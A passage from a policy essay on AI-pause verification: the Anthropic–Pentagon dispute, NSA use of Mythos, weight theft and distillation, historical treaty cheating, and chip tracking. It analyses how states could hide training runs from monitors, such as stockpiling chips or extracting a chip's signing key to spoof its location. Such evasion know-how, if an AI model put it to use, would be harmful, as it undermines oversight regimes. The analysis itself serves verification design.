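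The developer would need staff with security clearances, a closed-off part of its cluster and executives prepared to deceive the other parties. Its pledge would forbid a classified run if it limited the size of training runs, but not if it covered only public releases. Many employees could notice a large run, because researchers compete for chips and would ask where 100,000 of them had gone for 100 days. Embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed might ask too, although they would probably lack the clearance to get an answer. A team that adapted a finished model on a few hundred chips would attract much less attention.

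Reporters have so far found something closer to adaptation. In the first week of June 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. The newspaper's two unnamed sources said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran, according to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* describes the engineers' job as adapting the model and supporting its use, and it is unclear whether they took part in live operations. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they trained a new model for the agency. The accounts do show that a frontier developer's staff can work inside an intelligence agency for some time before the public hears about it.

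Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, although the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that the use of Claude posed a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

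Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the courts split. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one of them as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other, 2–1. The second statute does not require hostile intent, and the majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not alter the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18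 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the judges to grant the rehearing, based on the court's record in similar cases.

The Pentagon kept using Claude during the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. On 20 November its technology chief, Emil Michael, said it no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

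The dispute is a mixed precedent for a slowdown. Anthropic refused the Pentagon and survived, but it refused only particular uses, and by April the NSA was using its new cyber model, Mythos, despite the blacklisting. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. Within days of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. A pause would therefore have to include every leading developer to leave an agency without a willing supplier.

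### What a government can compel

During the February talks, Pentagon officials also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress passed for the Korean War. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Hegseth eventually excluded the company instead of forcing it to cooperate.

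The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before all others. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 such orders a year, and few attract notice. The Act would suit an agency that wanted chips or computing time, because companies already sell both and the agency would only need its orders filled first. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, which it has done dozens of times.

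Ordering a company to train a new model would be harder. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless the department directs otherwise. A developer that had stopped training might claim this exception, but one that had only slowed down could hardly do so. The government has used the Defense Production Act before to order a product outside a company's usual business. In March 2020, President Trump ordered General Motors to produce ventilators, although the carmaker had already begun preparing to make them. The Act also excludes employment contracts, so even if an agency could put its order ahead of a developer's other work, it could not use the Act to stop the engineers from resigning.

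Other powers are weaker or untested. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case when it found another way in. As a result, no higher court decided whether the government can force a company's programmers to write software for it.

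American officials have been more successful at making companies stop. The order of 2 June expressly disclaims any power to license AI models (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*), and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form. Yet ten days later the Commerce Department sent a letter that took two of the world's best models off the market. The letter rested partly on a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before applied its export rules to access to a model. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) warns that such one-off decisions can add up to a system of rules that nobody has debated. On the day of the second letter, another developer said it was releasing its new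 models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

*License To Model* describes a pattern in which Washington wants unrestricted use of AI for itself while limiting what others abroad can access. If this is right, a government might welcome a pause in commercial releases and still press ahead in secret. It would keep its own copies, and its rivals would have less to buy or imitate.

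The Chinese government needs fewer legal arguments to get a developer's help, because Chinese law already obliges companies to assist intelligence work. A Chinese developer that refused could expect little help from the courts. It is not publicly known whether the Ministry of State Security has ever asked a Chinese developer to train a model in secret.

### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

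In late 2026 the NSA tried to restrain the labs. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the agency that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, the scrambling that keeps messages and payments private. The labs had not broken it but believed they plausibly could if they spent enough compute, VandeHei reported.

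On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei wrote that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the results, and that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied. The day before the Times report, the NSA had publicly urged organisations to replace vulnerable encryption. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large technology companies backed that call, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

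Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint reply on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They announced no pause and, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the news agency AFP took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing.

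The agency asked two companies that depend on the government's goodwill to pause work in one narrow field, and it is unclear whether they did. Nobody has pointed to a law that would have forced them to. The labs answered that a halt would not stop people who ignored it, which is the same argument sceptics make against a slowdown agreement.

The NSA's terms would largely have moved the work under the agency's supervision rather than ended it, and no report suggests that the agency offered to pause its own code-breaking. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the agency already knew. In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, which apparently already knew of the method, IBM kept it secret, and academics did not publish it until about 1990. The NSA could have made its 2026 request because the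 labs had overtaken it, or because it wanted to protect a method of its own.

### A state's own programme

No public evidence shows that an American or Chinese intelligence agency has trained a frontier-scale model. No public evidence rules it out either.

As far as is publicly known, American intelligence agencies buy their advanced AI. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for them, and the NSA has since used Mythos. In September an NSA official predicted that analysts would soon use AI tools to weigh scattered pieces of information much faster than they can with current methods, which can take days or weeks (Defense One, 2026). The NSA director's reported alarm about Mythos suggests that the agency either had no model as good at breaking into computers or had not tried one on the government's own systems. This is weak evidence, because some of the best tools at the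 agency's headquarters have long been highly classified, as VandeHei notes, and an agency with a strong model of its own would still want to inspect everyone else's.

China's known frontier models come from companies and openly state-backed institutes. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military intelligence tool on Llama, a model whose weights Meta had published for anyone to download. The version they used had 13 billion weights, which was small even then. The public knows nothing about training runs at the Ministry of State Security.

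Intelligence agencies have secretly been ahead of public research before. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography (the method that lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key) in the early 1970s, a few years before academics did, and the agency hid this until 1997. That work took a few clever people and hardly any equipment, but training a frontier model takes a very large cluster. The NSA's best-known data centre, in Utah, was designed for 65 megawatts. If the agency emptied it and filled it with H100s, which need about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, it could run about 46,000 of them. Those chips would need about seven months for a training run that takes 100,000 chips 100 days, and the newest models have probably taken more compute than that.

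A determined government could finish the same run faster. In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for its Argonne laboratory. Each chip is roughly twice as fast as an H100, so Solstice could finish the run in about 50 days. Solstice is meant for scientific research, and nothing suggests that intelligence agencies plan to take it over. Nvidia and Oracle are supplying it, and a secret cluster of that size would also need suppliers, builders and a lot of electricity. How much of this other states could detect is a separate question.

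A pause among companies would not directly stop a state AI programme. It would cut off new models and published methods that a state team could learn from, which might matter a good deal to a team that was behind.

### Theft

An intelligence agency that steals a model's weights gets the trained model without paying to train it. It needs access to the weights, through a network or an insider, and enough chips to run the copy. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described 38 general ways an attacker might steal weights. They concluded that no developer could yet protect its weights from the most capable states, and that doing so would take years of work and help from governments.

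No government has publicly confirmed that a foreign service has stolen a leading developer's frontier weights. According to one report, the June export order reflected concern about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer cautions that the report rested on a single source and that, according to Anthropic, officials never raised the matter. The worry was that such a group might reverse-engineer the model or distil it, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. Distillation requires only enough access to ask the model a very large number of questions, so it can be done without stealing the weights.

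A state that has chips may gain more from stolen research than from stolen weights, because research methods would help it build the next model as well as run the current one. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China. The secrets concerned the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers, and prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

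Outsiders might never learn that a model was stolen, since a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Even a developer that discovers the theft may not disclose it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. The company told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, and The New York Times reported the breach more than a year later.

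A pause would make theft more rewarding because a stolen model would stay at the frontier until someone broke the agreement, whereas it goes out of date within months while the labs race. However, an agency could steal nothing more capable than the labs' strongest unreleased models, and a pause would give the labs time to secure those properly. For a country well behind the frontier, one successful theft could still replace years of development.

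### Whether a pause would slow the agencies too

If agencies depend on commercial talent and chips, stopping the companies should slow the agencies as well. The events of 2026 give this objection a good deal of support. The NSA brought in Anthropic engineers to get the most out of Mythos, and an order aimed at Anthropic threatened the agency's own work. Agencies would also struggle to match private pay, since most American civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year and leading AI researchers earn many times that.

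A pause would weaken that dependence, however. Engineers with no frontier models to build would be easier to recruit, for patriotic reasons if not for the salary, and an agency would need fewer of them now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Hardware would also be easier to get. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost about 4 per cent of the main US intelligence budget, but during a pause an agency might be able to rent one that its owner had stopped using for training.

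The strength of the objection probably depends on how long an agency would need to acquire a cluster and a capable team. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, openly installed its first 100,000 H100s in an existing factory building in Memphis in 122 days. An agency that started from nothing when a pause began, and had to hide every purchase, would surely take longer, and its new team would then have to learn what the labs already knew. An agency that took over a paused lab's cluster and some of the people who ran it could skip most of that work. The objection is therefore strongest if the agreement accounts for the idle chips and keeps the staff occupied, for example on safety research. A pause that only told companies to stop training would leave both the chips and the staff available to governments.

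## How earlier agreements fared against secret programmes

Governments have often promised to give up weapons they could still build in secret. Some kept their promise, and others cheated for years. Whether they complied has usually depended less on the wording of the promise than on whether outsiders could inspect the sites where the work would happen.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

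The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Its members promised never to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins for use as weapons. A British draft had included a ban on research and a way to investigate suspected cheating, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

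The Soviet government was expanding its own programme as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that did weapons work under the cover of civilian biotechnology. In *Nuclear blindness* (1999), Christopher Davis, a former British defence intelligence specialist, counts 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff, plus perhaps 15,000 more at the Defence Ministry's own facilities. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any Biopreparat site.

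Few of these people officially knew what they were working on. Managers told outsiders that the institutes did civilian research, and told many of the staff that the work was for defence against germ weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 employees were cleared to know that the purpose was offensive, though many others must have guessed. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, kept two departments in every institute to guard its documents and communications. It also ran its own separate poisons programme.

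The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for 17 years. The most important clue came in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. That year a senior British official still called the threat of biological weapons "nebulous", according to Davis. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, citing a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that American intelligence on the subject in the 1970s was meagre and often of doubtful value. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to the Federation, his account showed that the effort was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

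Exposing the programme did not open it to full inspection. Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev. Soviet officials issued denials that at least one deputy foreign minister knew were false. A British and American team made the first visit to Biopreparat in January 1991. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and that September Russia promised unlimited access to non-military sites and talks about visits to military ones, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. British and American officials then visited four sites, in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. The visits stopped after Russian negotiators demanded access to American military laboratories overseas and a full set of agreed rules before any military site was opened. Outsiders have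 still not seen the main military institutes, and Russia now denies that the programme existed.

Soviet leaders had several reasons to cheat on a treaty they had just helped to write. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, stresses the role of Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with access to Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov saw military funding as the quickest way to catch up. Soviet officials also distrusted President Nixon's November 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up its biological weapons. When four of them toured the former American laboratories in 1972, the health minister complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told scientists that the Americans were still doing the same work.

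The US government had encouraged this suspicion with a secret deception campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that it had a hidden germ-weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake", although no available Soviet document shows that it influenced the decision to cheat. Similarly, an intelligence agency that exaggerated its secret AI work to impress a rival could give that rival a reason to break a slowdown agreement.

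The convention legally bound the Soviet state but almost completely failed to restrain its weapons programme. The prospect of inspections had more effect, at least on the parts of the programme that inspectors could identify. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing a timetable for destroying germ stockpiles and the machines that filled weapons with them, because negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty might soon bring foreign visitors. The military won several extensions, but most of that equipment was gone by 1991. Advanced research, which visitors would have found harder to recognise, continued.

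### Asilomar and the limits of a scientists' pledge

Western biologists were restraining their own use of genetic engineering in the same years. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules matched to the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants.

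The Asilomar conference has become a precedent in the debate about AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits it with doing much to keep research from getting ahead of what scientists understood about its risks. That is fair for open research, but the conference did not restrain secret state work. Its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended while their government was building Biopreparat, whose scientists went on to engineer bacteria that resisted several antibiotics.

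The pledge influenced scientists who needed grants, journals and their colleagues' good opinion. Scientists inside Biopreparat got money from the state and could not publish their weapons work anyway. *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 2026, has the same limitation. Its signatories can influence their own companies and perhaps embarrass colleagues who leave for a secret project, but they can't see what such a project does. Ovchinnikov's career also suggests that researchers who lack funding for open work may offer their ideas to a defence ministry.

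### The toxins that the CIA kept

The CIA's disobedience was much smaller, and it violated a presidential order rather than a treaty. In February 1970 Nixon extended his ban to toxins and ordered the destruction of all stocks not needed for defensive research. The army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, in Maryland, was holding several germs and toxins for the CIA, and army records indicate that the laboratory destroyed most of them. But about 11 grams of shellfish toxin went to a CIA storeroom in Washington and stayed there for five years.

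The story came out at hearings of the Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975. The committee's transcript, *Intelligence Activities* (1976), shows how few people such a decision can involve. A branch chief, after talking to the officer in charge of the project, decided to keep the toxin because it had been hard to extract and there would be no future source. They told no superior. A CIA official estimated that the amount could kill at least 14,000 people if swallowed.

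It is less clear whether the two men defied an order. Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, and one of his deputies recalled giving clear instructions to destroy the stock. The Church Committee found no written order, and the former branch chief, Nathan Gordon, told it that nobody had ordered him to find and destroy the toxins. According to Time, the order should have reached Gordon through Sidney Gottlieb, the head of technical services. Gottlieb had destroyed a set of files before retiring. Only two or three CIA officers at a time were cleared to know about the work at Fort Detrick, and they wrote little down.

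The CIA itself found the toxin before the Church Committee publicised it. William Colby, a later director, had repeatedly told staff to report any questionable past activities. In April 1975 an officer who was not directly involved mentioned the Fort Detrick project, and the CIA searched and found the toxin on 20 May. It then told the White House and Congress.

Nixon's order did end the larger programme. The CIA could not make the toxin itself, so once Fort Detrick stopped production, the agency had only what it had saved. The two officers saved it because the agency could not replace it. The weights of a strong AI model are also expensive to produce and take up little space. If a slowdown agreement required agencies to delete certain models, an official might think it foolish to destroy something that nobody was allowed to make again. An agency that kept one copy would not have a growing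 programme, but outsiders would be very unlikely to find the copy.

### Iraq's undeclared nuclear work

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), unlike the biological convention, required inspections. Members without nuclear weapons, including Iraq, promised not to acquire them and accepted checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the standard agreement of the 1970s, a state listed its nuclear sites and material, and inspectors checked that none of the listed material had gone missing. They had little power to look elsewhere. The agreement allowed the IAEA to request a "special inspection" of another site, but in practice the agency needed credible evidence of a violation first.

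During the 1980s, Iraqi scientists secretly worked on uranium enrichment at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, while inspectors regularly visited other buildings on the same site to account for reactor fuel. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. One of Iraq's methods used large electromagnets, an approach that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and that Western analysts were not looking for. The secret work lasted about ten years and was discovered only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council had given inspectors far wider powers.

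The legal duty failed again, and so did deterrence, because Iraq had good reason to think inspectors would not look in the right buildings. The limited checks may still have had some effect. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, reviewed the history of nuclear inspections and found no known case of a state diverting enough material for a bomb from a site under these agreements. Baker does note that Iraq planned to take uranium from an inspected reactor after invading Kuwait. Iraq dropped the plan when coalition bombing accidentally destroyed other equipment it needed.

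Negotiators had left undeclared sites out of the standard agreement partly because they expected national intelligence agencies to find and report them. After Iraq's secret programme was discovered, governments negotiated a supplement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report related activities, such as making centrifuges for enriching uranium. Inspectors can visit those locations at 24 hours' notice and, with some qualifications, take environmental samples anywhere in the country. More than half of the NPT's members without nuclear weapons had adopted the protocol by 2023, but it remains voluntary.

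An AI agreement that monitored only declared facilities would repeat the original mistake. Every chip in those buildings might be doing permitted work while an agency trained a model on hidden chips elsewhere. If monitors looked only for large clusters of the best-known chips, a government could also evade them as Iraq did with its magnets, by using a slower method they had dismissed as impractical.

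### The 1963 test ban

Governments can also avoid secret violations by leaving activities that are hard to verify out of the agreement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Americans asked for seven visits a year and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than findings from seismology. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work.

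The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. An opinion article in The New Indian Express says, "The treaty banned only what could be seen." Members have mostly kept to it. The main doubt is over a flash that an American satellite detected above the ocean south of Africa in September 1979, which may have been a secret test. The two superpowers carried out hundreds of underground tests and kept developing new weapons.

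States were deterred from testing in the open air because they could expect others to notice. The underground tests did not violate the treaty, so its good compliance record is little evidence of whether it restrained nuclear weapons development. Similarly, an AI slowdown agreement that limited only very large training runs might have an excellent compliance record while agencies improved their models through many smaller runs or found better ways of using finished ones.

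The later history is more encouraging. Scientists from many countries spent two decades working out how to detect underground nuclear tests before governments signed a complete ban in 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, but its organisation's monitoring network, designed to have about 300 stations, has detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

### Missile inspections under the INF and START treaties

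The inspection of American and Soviet missiles is the favourable case. The first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on national technical means (a state's own tools for watching others without their help) because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed more than 2,600 of them. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and its successor, New START, limited long-range weapons.

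Under these treaties, each side told the other where its missiles were and when it destroyed any. Inspectors checked those reports, mostly by counting and measuring, under yearly quotas that ranged from 10 to 28 inspections. They visited only declared sites, and each government used satellites and other intelligence to look for undeclared ones. Both countries had reached START's final limits by 2001.

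The one serious accusation of secret cheating came in 2014, when the United States said that Russia had tested a missile banned by the INF Treaty. The right to inspect under the treaty had expired in 2001, so the discovery was mainly the work of American intelligence. Baker estimates that Russia had begun developing the missile about five years before the accusation. He tentatively concludes that the accusation came soon enough, because five years later Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet Union's pre-treaty intermediate-range force. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

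For decades, legal duty and deterrence together helped maintain limits on American and Russian long-range missiles. Each side also had little to gain from hiding a few more weapons, since it already had enough to destroy the other. Cooperation could still end without secret cheating. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

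### How well the strongest systems have done

Baker compared the records of three groups of nuclear treaties and drew a fairly hopeful conclusion. In each group, the strongest widely used inspection system had no known major failure, though some weaker earlier systems missed serious violations.

| Treaties | Strongest system | Serious cases it is known to have faced | Record of weaker systems |
|---|---|---|---|
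| Non-proliferation | Standard inspections plus the Additional Protocol | Iran's undeclared nuclear activities, which inspectors confirmed | Inspectors missed secret sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
| US–Russian arms limits | Data exchange, inspections and national technical means | One banned Russian missile, which the United States detected | Both sides made accusations, many of them ambiguous |
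| Test bans | The global monitoring network | No clear violation, though the network detected all six tests by North Korea, which had not signed | The 1979 flash remains unexplained |

Baker judged the non-proliferation systems by comparing a published list of states that had sought nuclear weapons with the dates on which states accepted the stronger inspections of the Additional Protocol. Seven states had pursued the bomb while they were members of the NPT, and none is known to have acquired it before leaving. Only Iran had pursued it with the Additional Protocol in force. For the missile treaties, Baker relied largely on what the two governments said about each other's compliance. For the test bans, Baker used the known explosions and the absence of serious accusations.

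The record contains too few attempts at cheating to be a strong test of the Additional Protocol. The protocol may have deterred states that might have cheated, or those states may have declined to sign it. Even in Iran, inspectors seem to have needed tips from other governments to find at least some suspicious sites, and nobody has established how long the activities had gone on before inspectors took samples. The IAEA is also slow to conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. For 2021, it reported that it was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

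Detecting a secret programme did not always stop it. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared, which was a success for the older, weaker inspection system. But diplomacy failed, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

In Baker's comparison, inspectors who could visit undeclared places had a better record than those who could not, and governments usually accepted strong inspections only after experience with weaker ones. An AI agreement might therefore have to begin with inspections that a secret state programme could evade, and negotiators would need to ensure that inspectors' powers could be expanded quickly.

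### The programmes that nobody found

All these judgements depend on violations that became public. A programme that stayed secret would appear in the record as compliance. More careful counting can't correct for this, because nobody knows how many cases are missing.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes have stayed hidden. A government that builds the bomb to deter enemies or gain prestige usually wants others to know. Of the ten states widely believed to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. New leaders also sometimes reveal their predecessors' programmes, as happened in South Africa.

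Both reasons are less reassuring for AI. An agency that used a secret model to break into foreign computers would lose much of the benefit by revealing the model, because its targets would improve their defences. A change of leadership might eventually expose the programme, but perhaps long after it had served its purpose.

The way the known programmes came to light is also discouraging. A defector exposed Biopreparat, an internal inquiry found the CIA's toxin, and Iraq's enrichment work came out because Iraq lost a war. Routine monitoring of an agreement uncovered none of them, and two of the discoveries depended on events that other governments could not have planned.

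Even a record in which nearly every secret programme eventually came out would leave room for short ones. Suppose that a programme has a 20 per cent chance of exposure each year, and that the chance stays the same however long it has lasted. The probability that it remains secret is then

after 17 years: 0.8^17 ≈ 0.02

after 3 years: 0.8^3 ≈ 0.51.

If secret programmes had a 20 per cent chance of being discovered each year, about half would stay hidden for three years and almost none for as long as Biopreparat did. The 20 per cent is an assumption, but at any constant rate a short programme is more likely to stay hidden to the end than a long one.

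The historical record can also make agreements look worse than they are, because when a government decides not to cheat for fear of discovery, that decision rarely leaves any public trace. The record includes false alarms too, such as the faulty intelligence about Iraqi weapons in 2002 and 2003. Known cases therefore can't provide a reliable probability that a state would successfully hide an AI programme. They are more useful for showing what made particular programmes easy or hard to find.

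### What made programmes easy or hard to hide

Size made a secret programme easier to detect only when its facilities or equipment were distinctive. Biopreparat had dozens of sites and tens of thousands of staff, but much of its equipment looked like that of an ordinary biotechnology firm. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos, which are large and hard to mistake for anything else, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places large AI clusters between the two. A cluster is hard to overlook because it needs thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of power, but its purpose would be as hard for outsiders to judge as a fermenter's.

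Tests of missiles and nuclear bombs also produce flights or explosions that others can detect from a distance, and builders normally run such tests before relying on the weapons. But an agency can test a new AI model inside the building where it was trained. The hardware is therefore the part of an AI programme that most resembles a missile force, while the research is closer to biology, where a small team can do forbidden work in an ordinary laboratory.

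The New Indian Express article objects to Amodei's comparison of his speed limit with missile treaties, because a satellite can count missiles but cannot measure how fast an AI system is improving itself. The objection is sound for satellites. Negotiators could partly answer it by limiting something easier to count, such as chips or the computing power used for research, though an agency that found more efficient methods could advance without breaking the limit.

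Biopreparat also suggests that large conspiracies don't always leak quickly. It divided the work so that most employees never officially learned its purpose, and Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad. An AI project would probably have fewer potential defectors, although a larger share of its staff might have to understand what they were building.

Secret AI programmes differ from secret missile programmes most in speed. The United States took about five years to accuse Russia of violating the INF Treaty, but the delay was tolerable because Russia deployed the missile slowly. In five years, an agency with 100,000 H100s could complete 18 consecutive training runs of 100 days each. Monitoring would have to work many times faster than it did for missiles to catch a secret AI programme before it finished its first model.

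## What monitoring of chips and data centres could reveal

People outside a data centre can't see a training run, but somebody has to make, sell, house, power and cool the chips it runs on. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) argued that compute is unusually useful for governing AI because outsiders can detect large amounts of it, governments can keep it from particular users, and its quantity can be measured.

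A search for hidden capacity, the AI chips outside every declared facility, would begin with subtraction:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips scrapped − chips in declared facilities.

The remainder would include clerical errors and stock in warehouses as well as any secret cluster. To tell them apart, investigators would look for buildings that could house a cluster, using satellite images, electricity records, purchases of specialised equipment and informants. The subtraction has to be very accurate because the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A 1 per cent error in the number made would be 200,000, enough for two clusters of the size in the earlier training example.

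*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies three problems in enforcing any limit on computing: keeping declared chips from doing forbidden work, making sure that new chips go to declared facilities, and finding existing chips that somebody has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, sorted the measures in eight published proposals by the problem each would address and found that most of the attention had gone to declared chips. They expect enforcement to fail first in the search for hidden ones. Inspectors can cut the power to chips they have found, and governments can halt production of new ones, but neither remedy affects hidden chips.

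If no new chips could escape monitoring, the search for hidden chips would matter mainly when the agreement began, because a state's only hidden chips would be those it had set aside beforehand.

### From the factory to the buyer

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to detect, and newer training methods can make several smaller sites work as one, but the chips come from very few places. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed, which would require access but no new technology. Alternatively, future chips could prove where they are by answering signals from servers at known locations. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is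 nearby. However, anyone who extracted the secret key with which a chip signs its replies could make it appear to be somewhere else, and a well-funded intelligence agency might manage this.

TSMC dominates both the manufacture of advanced processors and their packaging with memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore record nearly every new AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

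Factory records may not show who really bought the chips, however. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside chips) from TSMC, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had sold, but it did not know that Huawei was the buyer. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, and researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek concluded that it performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. If Huawei lost none in assembly, two million dies would make one million 910Cs, equivalent to about 600,000 H100s.

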